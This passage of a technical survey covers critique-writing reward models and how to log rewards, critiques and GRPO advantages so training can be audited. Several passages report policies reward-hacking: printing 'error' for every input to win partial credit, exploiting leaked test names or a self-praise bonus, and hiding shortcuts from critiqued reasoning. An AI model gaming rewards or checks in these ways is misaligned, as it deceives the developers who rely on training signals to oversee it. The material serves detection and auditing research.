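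R-Align gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the critique matches the reference judgement. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with R-Align and, separately, with outcome-only rewards, then used each resulting model to train a policy that began with an average score of 53.9.

| Reward model | Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Spurious share | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
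| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Outcome-only training | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

R-Align had the best result in every column. Part of the fall in spurious correctness may come from learning Gemini's way of explaining things, because Gemini wrote the reference judgements for both training and testing. That concern doesn't apply to the policy's improvement. But outcome-only training made the critiques worse without making the policy worse, so critique quality and policy quality are less closely related than the high correlations suggest. With a smaller starting model, outcome-only training left spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 almost unchanged.

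In RM-NLHF, a correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the main arguments in the critique overlap enough with those in a human critique. Most preference data has no human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the reward model changed. Because this second model is scalar, an auditor can read a critique that earned a bonus but can't see why it earned one.

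The paper reports that the smaller RM-NLHF model averages 64.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 without the bonus. But the seven scores it lists average 63.4, which cuts the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9. In policy training, the version with the bonus did clearly better. Four AI judges preferred answers from the resulting policy 52.3% of the time and answers from the policy from outcome-only training 39.4% of the time, with the rest mostly ties. The preferred policy wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its lead.

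*EnGRICH* keeps more of the detail in human critiques. One model learns from them to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another checks whether the reward model's critique matches, misses or misstates each point. With $m$ matches, $u$ missing points and $e$ errors, the critique's score is

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that matches two of four points and omits the others scores 4/6 = 0.67. If it misstates one of the others instead of omitting it, the score falls to 4/7 = 0.57. The score therefore checks accuracy, but only for claims about the listed points. When all of the reward model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, the model revises one of them using the list, without being shown which response was preferred.

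The study compares the main methods on the same starting model, Gemma 3 12B, and then trains a policy with each resulting reward model.

| Training of the reward model | Average on seven benchmarks | Policy: following instructions | Policy: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 19.2 |
| Rationale consistency | 66.6 | 83.6 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 21.4 |

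EnGRICH has a substantial lead in this comparison, but the two earlier methods did not clearly improve on rewarding verdicts alone. Rewarding rationale consistency did slightly worse, and RM-NLHF did about the same. The rationale-consistency method was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the other methods, including RM-NLHF, used 60,000. The benefit of critiques therefore probably depends heavily on how developers turn them into a reward, and EnGRICH's advantage still needs an independent test.

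### Better critiques or better-looking ones

All of these methods reward text for resembling other text, so they might teach a reward model to write convincing critiques without changing how it reaches its verdicts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this kind of unfaithfulness among the biases that arise when training optimizes a stand-in for good reasoning. Penalizing a policy's written reasoning carries a similar risk, because the policy may stop mentioning a shortcut but keep using it.

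Some of the reported improvements could be cosmetic. RM-NLHF's critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after outcome-only training, and used "incorrect" more and "comprehensive" less. A model could learn that vocabulary from human critiques without getting better at finding mistakes. The risk is greater in *ConsistRM* (2026), which rewards critiques for resembling the model's other critiques of the same pair, and so favors any mistake that most of them share.

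But the critiques also became more useful, which a purely cosmetic change would not explain. Wang and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, revise responses using only the critiques. On a set of programming problems, the revised answers were right 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with those from outcome-only training. *EnGRICH* also reports better revisions. A model can't fix a program using a critique that merely sounds specific, so these critiques must have identified more of the real faults.

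This answers the objection about the critique's content, but it doesn't show that the score depends on the critique. A model could find the real faults, describe them well and still base its score on something else. Better verdicts and policies don't rule that out either.

Directly rewarding models for depending on their reasoning has had mixed results. Yu and colleagues added rewards for the reasoning's causal importance and for reasoning that leads another model to the same answer. Both measures improved, and accuracy did not fall. *Why2Speak* (2026), which covers models that decide whether to act, found no measurable benefit from a similar reward. One explanation is that the model learned to depend on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content. A developer who tries this with a reward model should therefore include a control in which meaningless text of the same length replaces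 the critique.

Having the judge write notes before scoring may be more reliable. Tapwal and colleagues tested a procedure in which the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and gives a verdict. With this procedure, judges changed their verdicts in 5 to 22% of cases when the true labels replaced the swapped ones, down from 76 to 85%. Only telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference (76 to 82%) and left them more easily swayed when one summary contained padding.

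Part of that stability came from the judges declaring ties on 82 to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. This was right for two paraphrases of the same summary, but so many ties would provide little reward signal if the responses differed in quality. The study also covers only small models not trained as reward models, and it gives no confidence intervals. The principle is the same as in a rubric with a fixed formula, where the score has to follow from the written judgements on each item. Those judgements can still be wrong or reflect a cue missing from the notes, so an auditor would need to swap the labels and check the notes as well as the verdict.

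## Recording reasons during policy training

An auditor can test a critique only if someone saved it. Policy optimization can produce millions of critiques, but if the developer saves only the average reward at each step, the auditor has none to test.

### What to store for each reward

A complete record of one reward has eight parts.

| Part of the record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
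|---|---|
| Prompt and full response | What did the judge assess? |
| Policy checkpoint | Which version of the policy wrote the response? |
| Judge version | Which model gave the score, and could it do so again? |
| Judge instructions | Which criteria did the judge receive, and in what order did it answer? |
| Every sampled critique | Did the judge give the same reasons each time? |
| Parsed score and parser status | Did the judge give this score, or did a program fill it in? |
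| Rule for combining scores | How did several scores and penalties become one reward? |
| Final training signal | Did training make the response more likely or less likely? |

Some of these can change from one reward to the next, so recording them once per run may not be enough. *AgentTune* (2026) describes software for training agents that use tools. The software has an option to draw the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that the policy can't adapt to one wording. An auditor would then need the prompt behind each score.

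An auditor also needs to know whether the instructions put the critique before or after the verdict, since a critique written afterwards can't have produced the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions, using judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Putting the verdict first gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. In seven of eight settings, another model also rated critiques written after the verdict as supporting it more often than those written before.

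A judge model's version is hard to identify when another company hosts the model. The logger in *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for clinical modeling agents, stores the model name that the provider returns with each call, but a matching name doesn't prove that the model stayed the same. *Reward Engine* (2026) is stricter with its own checks, reusing a stored judgement only if the work being judged, its environment, the requirements and the version of the check all match.

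Policy checkpoints can be impossible to reconstruct. In *LocusRL* (2026), a study of models trained on competitive games, the researchers would need the original training records to tell which examples each checkpoint in an early batch of runs was trained on. The configuration file set a maximum of ten steps but doesn't show how many ran.

Running the judge again doesn't fill such gaps. Lyu and Rahmani, who argue for recorded derivations, point out that a repeated call doesn't show which intermediate decision led to the verdict. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) avoids the problem for coding agents by computing the reward from a signed log of what the agent did, such as which files it opened. Anyone with the log can recompute the reward, but this requires three extra containers per episode and slightly delays every action. When the task is writing a message to a friend, a log of actions wouldn't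 determine the score, so the record has to preserve the judge's opinion.

Using a critique-writing judge only to label data for a scalar model removes the reasons again.

### From a score to an update

Even a perfect explanation of a score doesn't explain what training did with it. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards. *JudgePanel* (2026) gives the usual formula for a response's *advantage*:

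$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four messages to the friend who lost his job, and the judge scores them 7, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. The judge might call the first message warm and practical in its critique, but training still makes that message less likely. If the other three messages had scored 6, the first would have had an advantage of +1.73 with the same critique and score. An auditor therefore needs the records for the whole group.

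Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how much better the best response was. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7.1 give the same four advantages as the original scores. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division. Without it, the advantages would be −0.25 and +0.75 for the original scores and only −0.025 and +0.075 for the closer ones.

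If all four messages score 7, every advantage is zero and none of the critiques has any effect. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward combines a judge's score with a test of the answer, a judge that gives every response in a group the same score adds nothing to their ranking. Coarse scores make ties more common. In all eight of Zhang, Li and colleagues' settings, judges that answered true or false on each criterion left more pairs of responses tied than judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10.

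### Failed parsing, penalties and disagreement

Sometimes a program can't read a score from a judge's output. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 3% of outputs for each of seven judges. In more than half of these failures, the judge wrote the score in words or reached the length limit before giving one. Even a 3% failure rate can affect many updates, because 22% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one failure if failures were independent.

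*SLCA-GRPO* (2026) and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) both assign a score of zero when parsing fails, so that malformed output can't earn a reward. This precaution can reverse an update. The table shows what happens to the four messages if the program can't read the last score, or if a length penalty lowers it.

| What happens to the fourth message | Rewards | Advantage of the first three | Advantage of the fourth |
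|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's 8 counts in full | 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| The program can't read the 8 and enters 0 | 7, 7, 7, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| A length penalty takes 1.5 off the 8 | 7, 7, 7, 6.5 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The last two rows have identical advantages. An auditor who had only the advantages could see that training discouraged the best message, but not whether a parsing failure or a deliberate penalty caused this.

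False zeros can bias training as well as add noise. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) reports judge failures in 11 of its training environments, including timeouts and replies with no verdict. The paper notes that a developer can retry or drop a lost session, but a false zero counts in training as a real grade, and such zeros tend to occur with particular behavior. If long responses caused more timeouts, for example, the policy would learn to write short ones.

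The order in which rewards are added and normalized also matters. *JudgePanel* normalizes each kind of reward separately and then adds the results. Suppose the four messages score 7, 7, 7 and 8 for quality, and the last loses 0.01 for length. If the developer adds first, the last message still has an advantage of +1.73. If the developer normalizes first and weights the two rewards equally, it gets +1.73 for quality and −1.73 for length, so the 0.01 penalty cancels the whole update.

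When developers sample several critiques of a message, as with DeepSeek-GRM, averaging the scores can hide disagreement. A mean of 7 could come from four scores of 7, or from two scores of 10 given because the message seemed honest and two scores of 4 given because it seemed cold.

An auditor who has every critique can measure how much the verdicts disagree. Zhang, Li and colleagues judged each response five times on each criterion and compared all ten pairs of verdicts, so a four-to-one split counts as 60% agreement. Asking a judge to assess all the criteria in one call saves computation, but it lowered agreement in seven of eight settings.

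### A grader whose reasons change the update

Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi describe in unusual detail how written assessments lead to policy updates. Their policy writes code, and automated tests decide whether each attempt passes. A grading agent then reads all the attempts at a task, inspects the code and runs its own checks. It scores each passing attempt from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the change is larger than necessary, and must cite evidence for criticisms. A formula converts the resulting ranking into a factor between 0 and 1.

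Suppose three of four attempts pass, and the grader finds two equally good and the third badly flawed. Under the settings used for Xiaomi's smaller model, the factors are 1, 1 and 0.2. The table compares the advantages from the tests alone with those from two ways of using the factors.

| Attempt | Factor | Tests alone | Factors redistribute credit | Factors replace the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
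| Passes, good | 1 | +0.25 | +0.34 | +0.45 |
| Passes, good | 1 | +0.25 | +0.34 | +0.45 |
| Passes, badly flawed | 0.2 | +0.25 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Fails | – | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.55 |

Xiaomi uses redistribution, which moves credit from a flawed passing attempt to the good ones and keeps the total credit for passing attempts the same. Replacing the rewards instead would make the flawed attempt less likely, even though it passed and the grader's assessment is the same.

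The researchers also tested a third rule, which reduced the advantages of lower-ranked attempts without giving the credit they lost to the others. Over 30 steps, the average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens under this rule, and from 46,500 to 69,900 with redistribution. At step 28, the policy solved 56.2% of tasks on a coding benchmark, compared with 62.2% with redistribution. The grader used the same criteria in both runs, so its assessments alone couldn't explain the difference.

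The training code also ignores some assessments. If a grade is unusable, for example because the ranking omits a passing attempt, the code uses the test results alone for the update. If the grader confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, the code sets the attempt's reward to zero before calculating the group average. A separate length adjustment can change the result again. An auditor who had the grader's text but no record of these steps might attribute an update to a ranking that never affected it.

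### Storing critiques and reading them

A run with 1,000 steps, 512 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt produces 4,096,000 rewards. If each reward has one 300-token critique, the critiques total 1.23 billion tokens, or about 4.9 GB at 4 bytes per token. Eight critiques per reward would take about 39 GB, which is still cheap to store.

Long agent sessions take more space than critiques. Xiaomi's largest runs used 25,088 attempts in each update, with 16 attempts for each of 1,568 prompts. If each attempt were 50,000 tokens long, about the length of attempts at the start of Xiaomi's smaller coding runs, one update would produce as much text as all the single critiques in the example run.

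In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) suggests logging only a sample of training responses if the volume is too high. A 1% sample of the example run would contain about 41,000 records, enough to study common faults, but there would be a 99% chance that the record of any particular reward was missing. Developers who log a sample should select whole groups, since nobody can recalculate an advantage from one response.

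Reading is the expensive part. At a minute per critique, the example run would take 68,000 hours, or about 34 years of full-time work. Auditors must therefore sample. If a fault affects a share $q$ of rewards, the chance that a random sample of $n$ records contains at least one case is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A sample of 299 records has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of rewards. For a fault that affects 0.1%, or about 4,100 rewards in this run, the auditor needs 2,995 records for the same chance. If the auditor overlooks half the cases, a 95% chance of finding the 1% fault requires 598 records.

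Sampling where a fault is likely to appear reduces the number of records needed. If a fault affects 5% of rewards from step 900 onwards, it affects 0.5% of the whole run. A random sample of the run would again need 598 records, but 59 from the last 100 steps would be enough. Zarov and colleagues looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that the policy had found an answer that worked everywhere. In one task, the policy had to build an interpreter for a programming format, but printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended on exactly that score. The researchers also examined the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment.

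Automated readers can cover the whole log, but they also need checking. Suppose one flags 90% of faulty records and 2% of sound ones, and the fault affects 0.1% of the example run. It would flag about 3,700 faulty records and 82,000 sound ones. Most of the flagged records would be sound, but they would still be a good place to start looking, because 70 of them drawn at random would have a 95% chance of including a real fault. Human review may be most needed for the faults it misses, since an automated reader can consistently overlook one kind of problem.

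Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could tell from a training log when a policy began exploiting its reward. They used one judge to score quality and a second to add a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as a response praising itself. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. The researchers could date this because they logged the two scores separately. They gave the agent a more ordinary log, with only the step, input, output and total score. All the features they rewarded, such as particular words or output formats, are easy to see in a response, so the test doesn't cover subtler shortcuts.

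*SearchArt* (2026) describes an automated reader that looks for unreliable verdicts in the training logs of a search agent. After each experiment, the developers add newly discovered tricks to the reader's instructions, because no fixed list could cover everything a changing policy might do.

### What developers found in their training logs

Verma's search agent shows how a total reward can conceal a failure. The agent's reward for answering questions was a weighted sum of five parts. One part was for a correct answer, and the other four covered conduct, such as whether the answer drew on the retrieved text and whether the agent repeated searches. By step 1,000 the total reward was about 0.50 and looked healthy, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. About 88% of answers still drew on retrieved text, so the agent was still earning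 points for conduct while getting more answers wrong.

The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting responses short and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The fault was in the rule for combining scores, which gave points for conduct even when the answer was wrong. Verma fixed it by multiplying the conduct points by a factor that falls to zero for a completely wrong answer. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness when developers add a judge's score to the result of an automated test. If the judge gives broken code 0.4 and its score has a weight of 0.5, the code receives 0.2 even though it fails completely.

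Verma's lesson about logs also applies to written critiques, although these runs used programmed checks rather than a judge that writes reasons. A critique that correctly praised the agent's use of sources would have explained why the agent earned points for conduct, but not why training favored wrong answers. Verma also recommends storing the versions of the reward code and the parser, so that developers can rescore old responses after fixing either one.

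Zarov and colleagues audited a much larger run, with 147 environments. Every one to three days they checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions and confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. They made 305 fixes in 114 sets of environment code. In 60 of these, the feedback to the policy had revealed part of the answer, such as the names of hidden tests. They found many kinds of fault in the policy's behavior before anyone noticed them in the code. Their safeguards also produced errors, including blocking honest work.

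*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on the models from its largest runs, says that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of logged sessions throughout training. This figure excludes cheating the grader missed. The grader sets the reward for confirmed cheating to zero, so the log must also include the original reward for readers to distinguish these cases from ordinary failures.

Developers can also use logs to explain a habit they weren't testing for. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word.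 The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

That comparison required the responses and the separate reward signals, but no critiques. It showed which reward was responsible, but not why that reward favored creatures. The habit also appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the data it used for a later stage of training. To trace a habit like this, an auditor has to know how a response was scored and where developers reused it. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.
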